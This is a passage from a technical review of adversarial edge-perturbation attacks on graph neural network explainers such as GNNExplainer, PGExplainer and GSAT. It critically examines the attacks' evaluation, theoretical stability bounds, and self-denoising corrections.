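| SA | 13 → 41 | 18 → 50 | 18 → 34 | 19 → 42 | 18 → 54 | 13 → 55 |
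| GraphSVX | 11 → 35 | 18 → 50 | 12 → 26 | 21 → 31 | 15 → 35 | 19 → 37 |
| Gem | 25 → 48 | 25 → 45 | 14 → 37 | 6 → 29 | 11 → 40 | 15 → 41 |

On the large version of MUTAG, which has 4,337 molecules, two chosen edge changes replaced 65 per cent of the five edges in GNNExplainer's explanation, or about three edges. Two random changes replaced 35 per cent. On OGBN-Products, a network of products that customers buy together, ten chosen changes replaced 42 per cent and ten random changes replaced 21 per cent.

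The budget matters because an added edge can itself enter the explanation and displace an old one. On OGBN-Products, ten added edges can displace ten of the 25 explanatory edges, or 40 per cent, so nearly all of the change there could come from the explainer marking the new edges, perhaps correctly. The same is possible for GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes and BA-Community. The datasets with a budget of two are better evidence. On MUTAG, the two changes can directly displace at most two explanatory edges, so on average at least one more was replaced by an edge that was already in the molecule.

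The deduction-based attack did at least as well as the loss-based attack for all three target explainers on every dataset. Its advantage was mostly below two percentage points for GNNExplainer, but it was 25 points for GSAT on BA-Community. Both attacks did better with a larger budget. They also did better when the explanation was smaller, since two changes cannot easily replace many edges.

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who does not know the explainer's loss and uses a generic one instead. On MUTAG, this attacker replaced 43 per cent of the edges in GNNExplainer's explanations, compared with 65 per cent for the attacker who knows the loss. Li and colleagues report that the generic attack still beat both simple baselines, random changes and "kill-hot", which deletes the highest-scoring edges outside the explanation. In their figures, however, kill-hot did better in two cases.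 It replaced 56 per cent of PGExplainer's edges on MUTAG, compared with 49 per cent for the generic attack, and was slightly ahead for GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes.

On MUTAG, kill-hot changed more than half of the explanation by deleting just the two highest-scoring edges outside it. The method requires no search, but it needs the edge scores, which an ordinary user never sees.

### Reruns and the choice of the worst graph

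GNNExplainer's explanations vary between runs, so some of the change might not come from the altered edges. Li and colleagues checked this by explaining each original graph five more times. On MUTAG, an average of 0.12 of the five edges differed, or 2 per cent, which is far too little to explain the effect of the attack. On Reddit, a set of discussion threads, reruns changed 18 per cent of the edges, compared with 48 per cent after the attack. PGExplainer and GSAT gave the same edges every time.

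The 2 per cent is much lower than the variation Kosan and colleagues found on the same molecules. Their figures imply that at least 36 per cent of GNNExplainer's edges changed between seeds, although they used ten edges instead of five. The likely reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues' version of GNNExplainer starts from the same values each time, since they list its mask learning as deterministic. For a user whose version starts from random values, the 35 per cent under random changes may be no more than a rerun would produce. The 65 per cent under attack would still be larger than the change from a rerun, but by a smaller margin.

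The attacks also keep the graph whose explanation changed most, while Li and colleagues describe no such choice for random changes. Choosing the worst graph is legitimate if the aim is to show that a damaging change exists. PGExplainer gives the same explanation for a graph on every run, so the damage will recur. GNNExplainer's explanations can vary between runs, so the choice may also favour a graph on which one run happened to go badly. Running GNNExplainer again on the chosen graph would remove this bias, but the attack reports the result of the run used to choose it.

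The attack keeps the worst of three graphs on MUTAG, which makes the comparison with random changes unfair. Suppose each of the five explanatory edges has an independent 35 per cent chance of dropping out of the explanation after two random changes. If the random method could also try three graphs and keep the worst, the average share of explanatory edges that drop out would rise from 35 to about 52 per cent. More than half of the attack's advantage for GNNExplainer could then come from having three attempts. The true contribution is probably smaller, because the three graphs the attack compares share some of their changes. The choice could matter more on OGBN-Products, where a budget of ten gives the attack eleven graphs to choose from.

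For PGExplainer on Tree-Cycles, the attack replaced 48 per cent of the explanation's edges, and extra attempts cannot account for this. Random changes replaced 5.3 per cent on average, so the worst of three random attempts can average at most three times that, or 16 per cent. Rerunning the explainer contributes nothing here, and the budget is only two edge changes. This is therefore some of the best evidence in the study that specific edges, and not just any edges, can redirect an explanation. The size of the gap is less certain. Only edges near a node can affect its explanation, and the attacks search this neighbourhood, but Li and colleagues do not specify whether the random changes also fall within it.

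The results for the four other explainers also suggest that luck was not the main cause. The attacks chose each altered graph by its effect on a different explainer, so a lucky run of that explainer would not affect the other four. On MUTAG, the same graphs changed 38 per cent of CAM's edges, 54 per cent of SA's, 35 per cent of GraphSVX's and 40 per cent of Gem's, compared with 11 to 18 per cent for random changes. The attacks seem to find changes that disturb explanations in general, so an organisation would gain limited protection from keeping its choice of explainer secret.

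The introduction of Li and colleagues' paper gives a transfer figure of 50 per cent for a surrogate explainer after two edge changes, which is too high. In the results, GraphSVX reaches 50 per cent only on BA-Community, where the listed budget is ten changes. With two changes, its highest figure is 37 per cent, on Reddit.

### GXAttack: flipping edges by probability

*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* introduced GXAttack, which assumes an attacker who knows everything about the GNN and the explainer. It targets PGExplainer's explanations of a two-layer graph convolutional network that classifies nodes.

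Flipping a pair of nodes means adding an edge between them if there is none and removing the edge if there is one. Even a graph with 299 nodes has 44,551 pairs, so trying every combination of flips is impossible. GXAttack instead gives each pair a probability of being flipped.

1. Set all the flip probabilities to 0.
2. Turn them into a graph with fractional edges. A missing edge with flip probability 0.2 counts as 0.2 of an edge, and an existing one as 0.8.
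3. Run the GNN and PGExplainer on this graph and compute the objective below.
4. Adjust the probabilities by gradient ascent to raise the objective. Then scale them back so that the expected number of flips stays within the budget.
5. After 100 rounds, draw actual flips according to the probabilities.

The objective has two parts:

$$\sum_{c} P(c \mid G)\, \ln P(c \mid \hat{G}) \; + \; \beta \left( 1 - \cos(M, \hat{M}) \right)$$

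$G$ and $\hat{G}$ are the original and altered graphs, and $M$ and $\hat{M}$ are the corresponding edge scores. The first part is highest when the GNN gives each class $c$ the same probability as before. The second part grows as the cosine similarity between $M$ and $\hat{M}$ falls. This similarity is 1 when the two lists of scores are proportional. The weight $\beta$ balances the two parts. Unlike the attacks by Li and colleagues, GXAttack does not require the explanatory edges to stay in the graph.

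The tests used seven ShapeGGen graphs, for which the correct edges are known. Accuracy was the Jaccard similarity between these edges and the highest-scoring quarter of edges. On Syn2, a graph of 299 nodes with 50 planted motifs, GXAttack lowered PGExplainer's accuracy from 0.641 to 0.375. The table compares GXAttack with two random methods on the same graph.

| Syn2 | GXAttack | Random flips | Random rewiring near the node |
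|---|---|---|---|
| Edges altered | 5.6 | 15 | 16 |
| Fall in explanation accuracy | 0.267 | 0.001 | 0.596 |
| Nodes with a changed label | 0.2% | 1.1% | 19.9% |
| Average shift in predicted probability | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Cosine similarity of explanations | 0.975 | 0.945 | 0.941 |

Random flips barely changed the explanations, even though there were nearly three times as many. But they could fall anywhere in the graph, and most pairs of nodes are too far from the target node to affect its explanation. The comparison therefore shows that GXAttack finds the right neighbourhood, but is weaker evidence that it finds the right edges within it.

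Random rewiring near the node damaged explanations far more than GXAttack did. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* sets this result aside because a fifth of the nodes changed their label. But explanations must also have suffered badly for the nodes that kept their label. Average accuracy over all nodes fell to 0.045, so the average for these nodes was at most 0.056. Rewiring at random and discarding cases with a new label would therefore also be a powerful attack, although it uses three times as many changes. Some of the damage may be trivial, since rewiring can remove the correct edges. A fair test would compare GXAttack with six random changes near the node that preserve the label and spare the correct edges.

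### Why cosine similarity ranked the attacks wrongly

On six of the seven graphs, cosine similarity was higher after GXAttack than after random flips, although it should be lower when an explanation has changed more. On Syn2 it was 0.975 after GXAttack, which ruined many explanations, and 0.945 after random flips, which left their accuracy almost unchanged. This is also a problem for the attack, because lowering cosine similarity is half of its objective and random flips lowered it more.

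This is probably because the measure includes edges far from the target node. If two explanations mark 200 edges each and share 195 of them, their cosine similarity is 0.975, but the five that differ may be the edges around the target node. Random flips, by contrast, lower the similarity by disturbing scores all over the graph, but they rarely touch the few edges that explain the prediction.

The stability score of Nerini and colleagues has the same weakness, because it depends only on the cosine similarity between the two lists of scores. Similarities of 0.975 and 0.945 give stabilities of about 0.89 and 0.83, so the stability score would also rank GXAttack as the milder change.

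*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* uses only synthetic graphs, partly because cosine similarity fails as a measure. But the share of changed edges also works without known correct edges, and Li and colleagues used it on real molecules. The study could therefore have used real data, but its evidence for GXAttack comes only from synthetic graphs of about 60 to 1,000 nodes. These graphs also suit the explainers. The study avoided larger ones partly because explanation accuracy would have been below 0.3 for most explainers, leaving little to attack.

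### What else GXAttack changed

GXAttack kept the label for at least 99.8 per cent of nodes on every graph, but the predicted probability shifted by an average of 0.09 to 0.16. Uncertain predictions shifted much more. On Syn2, nodes with an original probability between 0.5 and 0.6 moved by 0.35. There are only two classes, so a fall of more than 0.1 would have changed the label, and no label in this group changed. Most of these nodes must therefore have risen from near 0.5 to around 0.9. The GNN's evidence for the label clearly changed, so a faithful explainer might have to report different edges.

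Nodes with confident predictions give a cleaner test. On Syn2, for nodes with an original probability of at least 0.9, the attack changed the probability by only 0.003 on average, but explanation accuracy fell from 0.546 to 0.381 after about four edge flips. On Syn1, the smallest graph, the attack flipped almost no edges for nodes with confident predictions, and explanation accuracy barely changed.

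Li and colleagues also measured the model's confidence and found an average change of 0.0005 for GNNExplainer's graphs on MUTAG. This doesn't show that confidence was stable, because they averaged signed differences. If confidence rose by 0.2 for half of the molecules and fell by 0.2 for the other half, the average would be 0. The average absolute change, which is reported for GXAttack, would show how much confidence typically shifted.

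Another problem is that the accuracy score can fall even when an attack has not misled the explainer. The tests included an explainer that marks edges at random, which no attack can mislead, yet its accuracy on Syn2 fell from 0.170 to 0.096. This is probably because an added edge can enlarge the neighbourhood by bringing a new part of the graph within the GNN's reach, and each explainer marks a quarter of the edges within reach. Suppose a node has 20 edges within reach and five are correct. An explainer that marks exactly those five scores 1. If new edges bring the total to 40, the explainer must mark ten, so it scores only 0.5 even if it still finds all five correct edges.

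On Syn2, the random explainer lost 44 per cent of its accuracy and PGExplainer lost 46 per cent. On Syn1 and Syn3 to Syn6, the random explainer lost 21 to 35 per cent and PGExplainer lost 30 to 37 per cent. The two explainers' losses need not scale in the same way, but much of PGExplainer's loss on Syn2 may come from the score rather than from the explainer being misled. Reporting how many of the correct edges each explainer still finds would separate these two causes.

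The same caution applies to the evidence for transfer. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* tested several other explainers on the graphs built against PGExplainer. On Syn2, accuracy fell from 0.711 to 0.397 for GNNExplainer, from 0.708 to 0.397 for GradCAM, a gradient method, and from 0.713 to 0.394 for GNN-LRP, which divides the output score among paths through the graph. All three lost 44 or 45 per cent, almost the same as random marking. SubgraphX lost less, falling from 0.532 to 0.375. Integrated Gradients and PGM-Explainer started below random marking, so their results are not very informative. The transfer results of Li and colleagues are better evidence because they count the original edges that disappeared from an explanation of fixed size.

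It is also unclear how much the second half of GXAttack's objective contributes. The results stayed nearly constant when the weight $\beta$ varied from 0.000001 to 10. At the low end, the explanation hardly counts in the objective, so the attack should have changed it less. Raising the number of optimisation rounds from 100 to 300, however, increased the loss of accuracy on Syn2 from 0.269 to 0.364.

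### Attacks that change the prediction too

An earlier attack, GEAttack, had a different goal. In *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2023) first used GNNExplainer to detect tampering. They altered graphs with Nettack, which adds or removes edges to make a GNN mislabel a node. Nettack succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, but the added edges tended to rank high in GNNExplainer's explanation of the wrong label. Someone who noticed a strange prediction could therefore use the explanation to find the edges that caused it.

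GEAttack is designed to defeat this inspection. It adds a few edges to a target node so that the GNN gives the node a particular wrong label and GNNExplainer leaves the new edges out of its explanation. Fan and colleagues point out that these aims conflict, because a good explainer should mark an edge that causes the new label.

GEAttack changes the prediction, so a changed explanation is expected and is not a sign of fragility. The explainer fails by omitting the added edges that caused the new prediction. In the attacks by Li and colleagues, the added edges may appear in the explanation, and this counts as a success for the attacker. GEAttack also needs full access to the explainer. A robust explainer would have to withstand both kinds of attack, and a good result against one is weak evidence about the other.

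Changes that flip the label can also serve as explanations. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds counterfactual explanations using edges from attacks that flip it. In the paper's example, a bank's model approves a loan only for applicants with an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 but only three connections. No deletion can get her loan approved, but adding one suitable connection does, and it shows what was missing. Whether an added edge exposes a weakness or explains a decision therefore depends largely on whether the label changes. In the tests by Li and colleagues, at most 17 per cent of the altered graphs changed the label, and the attack discarded those graphs.

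### Newer tests sample changes instead of choosing them

Work from 2026 has broadened the tests but has not made the changes more damaging. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) proposes a set of measures that includes robustness to altered edges. This measure randomly adds and removes some edges to make copies of a graph, keeps the copies with the same predicted class, and computes the Jaccard similarity between the old and new explanations. A similar measure does the same for node features.

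Verma and colleagues, whose tests also sample changes, argue that the top edges of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are often scattered over the graph, and that scattered selections overlap less. Li and colleagues similarly found that some of PGExplainer's explanations broke into separate pieces under attack, although the original edges had been connected. A user might take this as a warning, but other explanations stayed in one piece after the attack, and their shape would not make a user suspicious.

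Testing random edge changes cannot replace a search for the worst case. On Tree-Cycles, PGExplainer's explanations kept about 95 per cent of their edges under random changes, but only 52 per cent after two chosen changes. A failed search does not prove that an explanation is safe either, since a better search might succeed. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) therefore aims for a guarantee that covers every change up to a set number of edges.

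## Why small changes move explanations

A small edit to the graph can change an explanation because it changes the GNN's internal values, which the explanation reflects. The explanation can also change when those values barely change. Several sets of edges may explain a prediction about equally well, so a slight edit can change which set the explainer picks, and the score of one edge may depend on the edges around it. Explainers that start from random values also vary between runs. A better explainer can remove some of these changes, but not those that reflect changes in the GNN's internal values.

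### How strongly the model reacts

*Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2021) derives upper bounds on how much the explanations from three methods can change. It compares the explanation for a node $u$ with the explanation for a slightly altered copy, $u'$, which has noise in its features, a few rewired edges, or both. The prediction should stay the same.

The simplest of the three methods is VanillaGrad, which scores each feature of a node by the gradient of the model's loss. Its bound is

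$$\lVert \nabla_{x_{u'}} f - \nabla_{x_u} f \rVert \le \gamma_3 \, \lVert x_{u'} - x_u \rVert, \qquad \gamma_3 = \lVert y_u - \hat{y}_u \rVert \, \lVert W_{fc} \rVert \, \lVert W_a \rVert^2$$

Here $x_u$ holds the node's features, $y_u$ is the true label, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_u$ holds the predicted probabilities. $W_a$ is the weight matrix for the node's own features, and $W_{fc}$ is the weight matrix of the final layer. The norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

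The proof goes as follows for a GNN with one round of message passing.

1. The model computes $h = \mathrm{softplus}(W_a x_u + W_n \sum_v x_v)$, where the sum runs over the neighbours and softplus is a smooth version of ReLU. The prediction is $\mathrm{softmax}(W_{fc} h + b)$.
2. By the chain rule, the gradient is $(y_u - \hat{y}_u)\, W_{fc}^T \, \sigma(W_a x_u + W_n \sum_v x_v)\, W_a^T$, up to its sign. The function $\sigma$ is the slope of softplus and lies between 0 and 1.
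3. Write the same expression for the altered node and subtract. Agarwal and colleagues take $\hat{y}_u$ to be the same for both nodes and leave out the neighbours' part, so the two expressions differ only in $\sigma(W_a x_u)$.
4. The value of $\sigma$ never changes by more than its input does, and its input changes by at most $\lVert W_a \rVert \lVert x_{u'} - x_u \rVert$. Multiplying by the norms of the other factors gives the bound.

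The definition of $\gamma_3$ above comes from the paper's appendix. The body of the paper instead describes the first factor as the difference between the predictions for the original and the altered node. But the proof assumes that the two predictions are equal, which would make $\gamma_3$ zero, so the appendix definition must be the intended one.

Suppose there are two classes, the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.90, and the norms of $W_{fc}$ and $W_a$ are 2 and 3. Then $\lVert y_u - \hat{y}_u \rVert$ is 0.14 and $\gamma_3$ is about 2.5. A feature change of length 0.1 can move the gradient by at most 0.25, and the gradient can be at most 0.85 long. If the model gives the correct class a probability of only 0.60, $\gamma_3$ rises to about 10. The formula also multiplies by the norm of each further layer, so with three layers in total, each with a norm of 3, $\gamma_3$ in the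 0.90 case would rise from 2.5 to about 23.

These numbers are upper bounds, and the actual change may be far smaller, so a high bound doesn't show that explanations are unstable. In this example the bound is at least four times too high, because $\sigma$ is never steeper than 1/4. A low bound is more informative, but it limits how much the scores change, while the user sees only their order. If the gradient moves by 0.25, two features whose scores are less than about 0.36 apart can still swap places.

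The gradient bound does not cover changes to edges, which is a bigger problem for this report's subject. If only an edge changes, $x_{u'}$ equals $x_u$ and the right-hand side is zero, so the bound implies that the explanation cannot change. However, a new neighbour $v$ adds $W_n x_v$ to the input of $\sigma$. The proof drops this term because rewiring has a low probability, but a rare change can still be large. The bound therefore holds only for noise in the features, and only if the predicted probabilities stay the same, not just the label.

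### Bounds for GraphMask and GraphLIME

GraphMask's bound does cover edge changes. For each layer of the GNN, its small scoring network takes the representations of an edge's two end nodes, joined into one list $q$, and outputs a score $z$ for whether the model needs the edge. The bound is

$$\lvert z' - z \rvert \le \gamma_4 \, \lVert q' - q \rVert, \qquad \gamma_4 = C_{sp}\, C_{LN}\, \lVert W_1 \rVert \, \lVert W_2 \rVert$$

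where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of the scoring network, and $C_{sp}$ and $C_{LN}$ limit how much its softplus and normalisation steps can magnify a difference. A change anywhere within the GNN's reach can alter $q$. In the first section's example, attaching node d lowers the number that arrives at a from 0.17 to 0.14. If the norms are 2 and 3 and the normalisation divides by 0.5, $\gamma_4$ is 12, and the score of a–b could move by almost 0.4. This constant consists entirely of GraphMask's own settings, so an explainer can magnify a change that was small inside the model. The proof treats the mean and spread used for normalisation as fixed after training. Standard layer normalisation computes them afresh from every input, and the constant would not hold for it in this form.

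GraphLIME fits a simple model to the neighbourhood of a node and gives each node feature $k$ a weight $\beta_k$. Agarwal and colleagues bound the change in this weight by

$$\lVert \beta_k' - \beta_k \rVert \le \gamma_2 \, \mathrm{tr}\left( \left( \frac{1}{e^T W^{-1} e} \right)^{-1} - I \right)$$

where $\gamma_2$ does not depend on the noise, $e$ is a column of ones, and the entries of $W$ are the factors by which the noise multiplies the similarity between nodes. With two nodes and a factor $a$, the trace works out as $2(1-a)/(1+a)$. If the noise makes the nodes less alike and $a$ is 0.9, the weight can move by at most $0.11\,\gamma_2$. But if the noise makes them more alike and $a$ is 1.1, the trace is about −0.10, and no distance can be below a negative number. The proof needs $W$ to be positive definite and checks this for only one vector. The GraphLIME bound therefore fails for about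 half of all possible noise in this small case.

### Measured instability on real graphs

In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, each explainer marked the top quarter of the features or edges. Instability was the normalised distance between the marks before and after the noise, so lower values mean more stable explanations. Two random selections of a quarter differ on average in 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375 of all entries, and randomly chosen edges scored almost exactly that on the first three graphs in the table. Those graphs each link similar people: bank customers, defendants released on bail, or credit-card holders. PubMed is a citation network like Cora.

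| | German credit | Recidivism | Credit defaulter | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.375 | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.196 | 0.195 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.377 | 0.374 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.192 |
| PGExplainer | 0.367 | 0.371 | 0.364 | 0.372 | 0.367 |
| GraphMask | 0.270 | 0.251 | 0.036 | 0.600 | 0.742 |
| VanillaGrad | 0.222 | 0.285 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.139 |
| GraphLIME | 0.096 | 0.264 | 0.225 | 0.052 | 0.440 |

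On the first three graphs, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer were hardly more stable under noise than random marking. Rerunning GNNExplainer without any noise might have changed its explanations about as much. The noise was also not tiny, since each feature had a 10 per cent chance of receiving a random shift with a standard deviation of 1.

A low score can also mean that an explainer largely ignores its input. On a citation network of 169,343 papers, GraphMask had the lowest instability of all nine methods, 0.125. It also had the highest unfaithfulness, 0.586, where random edges scored 0.431. (Unfaithfulness is the average gap between the model's output on the full input and on the explanation.)

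On German credit, the measured changes stayed below the bounds for all three methods, but this result from one dataset doesn't show that large weights cause explanations to change in practice. A test would be to train GNNs with smaller and larger weights on the same data and compare how much their explanations change. The large shifts in uncertain predictions under GXAttack are more direct evidence that models contribute to changes in explanations.

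### Two explanations that are almost tied

An explanation can also change completely when the model's output barely changes. Suppose a GNN scores a molecule by the stronger of two copies of a motif, such as two nitro groups. Copy A scores 2.00 and copy B scores 1.98, so the molecule scores 2.00. An explainer that penalizes size shows only A, because including B would not change the score. If an edit near A lowers its score to 1.95, the molecule's score falls to 1.98. If the model converts scores to probabilities with $\sigma$, the probability falls from 0.881 to 0.879. But the explainer now shows only B, which shares no edges with A, so the Jaccard similarity between the two explanations is 0.

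This model's score can never change by more than the larger of the changes in A and B. The explanation still jumps because it shows only the top candidate when two are nearly equal.

Making the model smoother does not prevent the jump. If the score is $\log(e^A + e^B)$ instead of the larger of the two values, the gradients for A and B are 0.505 and 0.495 before the edit, and 0.493 and 0.507 after it. Each changes by about 0.01, so any bound on that change would look excellent, but a user who sees only the top copy still gets a completely different one. An explanation large enough to include both copies would have stayed the same.

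Before the edit, the explainer's prediction loss is 0.127 if it keeps only A and 0.129 if it keeps only B. These losses are so close that a different random start may be enough for the explainer to keep B instead of A without any edit, which also accounts for some of the variation between runs.

### Models retrained without the explanation

It is harder to say how often real predictions have such alternatives. In a relevant experiment, Kosan and colleagues removed the explanatory edges from the graphs, trained a new GNN on the remainder with the same labels, and divided its accuracy by the original GNN's. If the removed edges held the only usable evidence, the new GNN should do much worse.

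The ratio mostly stayed close to 1, even after the ten highest-scoring edges were removed. With SubgraphX's explanations, it was 0.99 on Mutagenicity, where ten edges are about a third of an average molecule, and 0.92 on NCI1. It was 0.86 on IMDB-B, but Kosan and colleagues warn that the SubgraphX figures are unreliable because they had explanations for only a few graphs. In the reverse experiment, models trained only on the explanations usually fell short of the original accuracy.

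Kosan and colleagues' conclusion that explainers hardly capture the real cause of the GNN's predictions is stronger than their experiment supports. The new GNN may have learned to use evidence that the original one ignored, so a ratio near 1 mainly shows that the data contain more than one usable signal. The deletion can also leave traces. If an explainer marks the nitro groups and only their bonds are deleted, loose nitrogen and oxygen atoms remain, and the new model can learn that they indicate a mutagen. Retraining after removing ten random edges would show how much accuracy remains after any deletion of that size.

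A second experiment is more relevant because it keeps the original GNN. Kosan and colleagues removed the explanation from the graph and counted how often the prediction flipped. It flipped more often as they removed more edges, but seldom on Proteins and IMDB-B, whose graphs are large. The rarity of flips alone could mean that the explainer marked the wrong edges. Redundancy, where other edges support the same prediction, is the better account when the explanation is also sufficient by itself, as with PGExplainer on BA-2motifs.

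Some labels make ties between explanations almost unavoidable. If a GNN predicts "not mutagenic" whenever it detects no suspicious group, nearly any harmless piece of the molecule yields that prediction. These pieces are equally good explanations, so a small edit to the molecule can easily change which one the explainer returns.

### Scores that depend on neighbouring edges

Like PGExplainer, self-explaining models such as GSAT compute an edge's score from the representations of its two end nodes, which already contain information from more distant nodes. In the path a–b–c, node b normally receives 0.41 from c. If edge b–c drops to half its strength, b receives 0.20, so the network that scores a–b gets a different input even though a–b hasn't changed.

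Tai, Liu and colleagues tested this effect in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (May 2026). A self-explaining model scores the edges of a graph, the edges are scaled by those scores, and the same model then scores them again. The weights are fixed and the scoring is not random at this stage, so any difference between the two explanations comes from the scaled edges. If the explanations differ, the model is self-inconsistent.

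The experiments covered GSAT and three other designs: GAT, which uses attention weights as edge scores; CAL, which is designed to separate causes from correlations; and SMGNN, which penalises the sum of the scores. On BA-2Motifs, the edges of the planted house or ring kept nearly the same scores in the second pass. Most of the large changes were in a subset of the unimportant edges.

To account for this, Tai and colleagues propose that a trained model treats edges in one of three ways:

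- Positive-signal edges get a high score whatever surrounds them.
- Negative-signal edges get a low score whatever surrounds them.
- Context-driven edges have no signal of their own, so their surroundings determine the score, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Important edges should have positive signals, while unimportant edges can have signals of any kind. This would also explain how an important edge can drop out of an explanation even if its score doesn't fall. Suppose its score stays at 0.75 while a nearby edit raises a context-driven edge's score from 0.30 to 0.80. If the explanation has room for only one of them, the context-driven edge replaces the important one. Something like this may have happened in the attacks on MUTAG, where edges already in the molecule entered the explanation.

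Under the hypothesis, the signals come from properties that do not depend on context, such as the features of the end nodes. This fits BA-2Motifs poorly, because all its nodes start with the same features and only the structure around an edge can set it apart. A simpler account is that the edges of a house motif mostly border other edges of the same house. These edges all score near 1, so the second pass hardly weakens them, and the surroundings of an important edge stay much the same. Tai and colleagues say that they infer the three kinds of edge from behaviour and have no rigorous causal proof.

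### What pressure for short explanations does

SMGNN's loss includes $\beta$ times the average edge score, so a larger $\beta$ pushes the model towards shorter explanations. Tai and colleagues trained SMGNN on BA-2Motifs with different values of $\beta$. For each edge, they compared the change in its score between the two passes with the average change in the adjacent edges' scores. A high correlation suggests that the edge's score changes with those of the adjacent edges.

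With a small $\beta$, the correlation was higher for unimportant edges than for important ones, and accuracy was between 95 and 97 per cent. As $\beta$ grew, the important edges also began to vary with their surroundings. Accuracy was about 93 per cent at $\beta = 0.5$ and 81 per cent at $\beta = 1$, where the correlation for important edges could exceed that for unimportant ones. According to the hypothesis, the model no longer had enough total score to give every important edge a positive signal.

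The paper expresses this as a budget $K$ for the sum of all scores. The model stays within the budget with probability at least $q$ if

$$K \ge |E_p|\,\mu_p + |E_n|\,\mu_n + |E_c| \left( \mu_c + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}} \right)$$

where $|E_p|$, $|E_n|$ and $|E_c|$ are the numbers of positive-signal, negative-signal and context-driven edges and each $\mu$ is their average score. The formula adds little to the experiment. For $q = 0.8$ the term with the root is already 1, so the condition is no tighter than giving every context-driven edge the highest possible score.

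The scores of adjacent edges can be correlated without one driving the other, because the edges share a node and the scoring network uses that node's representation for both. The loss of accuracy shows that a strong penalty on explanation size can damage the prediction itself, so a short explanation from a model trained this way is not a sign of quality.

### Self-denoising

Tai and colleagues use the second pass to correct the first. If $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are an edge's two scores, the corrected score is

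$$\tilde{m} = \max\left(0,\; \left(1 - \eta\,\lvert m^{(1)} - m^{(2)} \rvert\right) m^{(1)}\right)$$

$\eta$ sets the strength of the correction, and values of 0.5 or 1 usually work well. Suppose an unimportant edge scores 0.80 on the first pass and 0.30 on the second, while an important edge scores 0.75 and then 0.73. The first pass ranks the unimportant edge higher. With $\eta = 1$, the corrected scores are 0.40 and about 0.74, so the important edge now ranks first. Any $\eta$ above 0.13 would fix the ranking in this example. If $\eta$ is too large, important edges can fall below unimportant ones whose scores happen to be consistent, because the scores of important edges also vary a little.

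The method needs no retraining and adds about 4 to 6 per cent to the computing time. The table shows the AUC before and after the correction. The AUC is the chance, in per cent, that a randomly chosen important edge scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one. In the 3MR and Benzene datasets, the label depends on whether a molecule contains a particular ring.

| | BA-2Motifs | 3MR | Benzene | Mutagenicity |
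|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 99.3 → 99.5 | 97.3 → 98.7 | 83.5 → 87.4 | 91.7 → 93.1 |
| CAL | 98.6 → 98.7 | 96.3 → 97.7 | 77.6 → 79.1 | 96.4 → 96.9 |
| SMGNN | 99.3 → 99.5 | 97.0 → 98.6 | 84.4 → 88.1 | 98.1 → 98.5 |
| GSAT | 99.3 → 99.4 | 98.4 → 99.2 | 90.7 → 92.2 | 99.0 → 99.1 |

The AUC rose in all 16 cases, though it often had little room to improve. Fidelity results were mixed. When CAL used a different GNN design, GraphSAGE, the share of Benzene predictions that changed when the model was given only the explanation rose from 6 to 15 per cent. Tai and colleagues attribute this to CAL's unusual way of predicting and to corrected graphs that differ from those it trained on.

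They also report better accuracy after briefly retraining the model's final classifier on the corrected explanations. Some of this gain must come from the retraining, because accuracy for SMGNN on BA-2Motifs was 95.5 per cent both before and after the correction and reached 100 per cent only with the retrained classifier. Retraining the classifier on uncorrected explanations would have been a useful comparison.

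An older correction, Explanation Ensemble, trains several models and treats edges on which they disagree as unreliable. Using five models increases computation by about 400 per cent. Applying self-denoising before the ensemble improved the results further, so the two methods seem to correct partly different errors.

The evidence so far is that self-denoising makes explanations more accurate on unaltered graphs. None of these experiments altered the input graph and checked whether the corrected explanation stayed the same. Edges whose scores change when their surroundings are faded plausibly also change score when an edge is added or deleted. If so, removing them should make explanations steadier.

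### Telling the model's part from the explainer's

The random start and the cut-off after $k$ edges are part of the explainer, so a user can deal with both without changing the GNN, by running the explainer several times and looking at the edges just below the cut-off. The constant $\gamma_3$ is a property of the model, since it contains only the model's weights and its error on the node. Near-ties involve both the model and the explainer, because the model or its training data supplies two good answers and the explainer shows only one. PGExplainer's dependence on context also involves both, because the GNN mixes neighbours into the representations and PGExplainer's own network turns these into scores. In a self-explaining model the two parts train together, so correcting the cause means retraining the model.

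When a single explanation changes, testing the old and new edges separately on the altered graph helps show whether the change comes from the model or the explainer. In the example with two motifs, the old copy alone gives a score of 1.95 and the new one 1.98. The model barely distinguishes them, so the switch comes from the explainer. When the edge a–c is added to the path a–b–c, however, the old path alone gives "positive" a probability of 0.88, while the new edge alone gives it more than 0.99. An explanation that now marks a–c therefore reflects a real change in the model's computation.

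## Whether explanations carry over to new graphs

Changing a few edges of one graph is a mild test compared with moving to a different graph. Papers on explainers often state that local explanations fail to generalise, which can mean quite different things:

- **A per-graph explainer learns nothing that it could apply to the next graph.** GNNExplainer's mask for a molecule with 31 bonds is a list of 31 numbers. Even if the next molecule also has 31 bonds, the seventh number has nothing to do with its seventh bond.
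- **A trained explainer does worse on graphs unlike those it trained on.** In the path a–b–c, suppose an explainer has learned to mark the edge a–b when b receives more than 0.3 from c. The usual value is 0.41. If b gains eight more neighbours with feature 0, the value drops to 0.21 and the explainer leaves the edge out. But the GNN still labels a positive, with a probability of 0.63, and the reason is still c.
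- **The pattern behind one prediction does not account for the same prediction elsewhere.** A GNN may call one molecule mutagenic because of an NO₂ group and another because of an NH₂ group. Both explanations are right, but neither applies to the other molecule.

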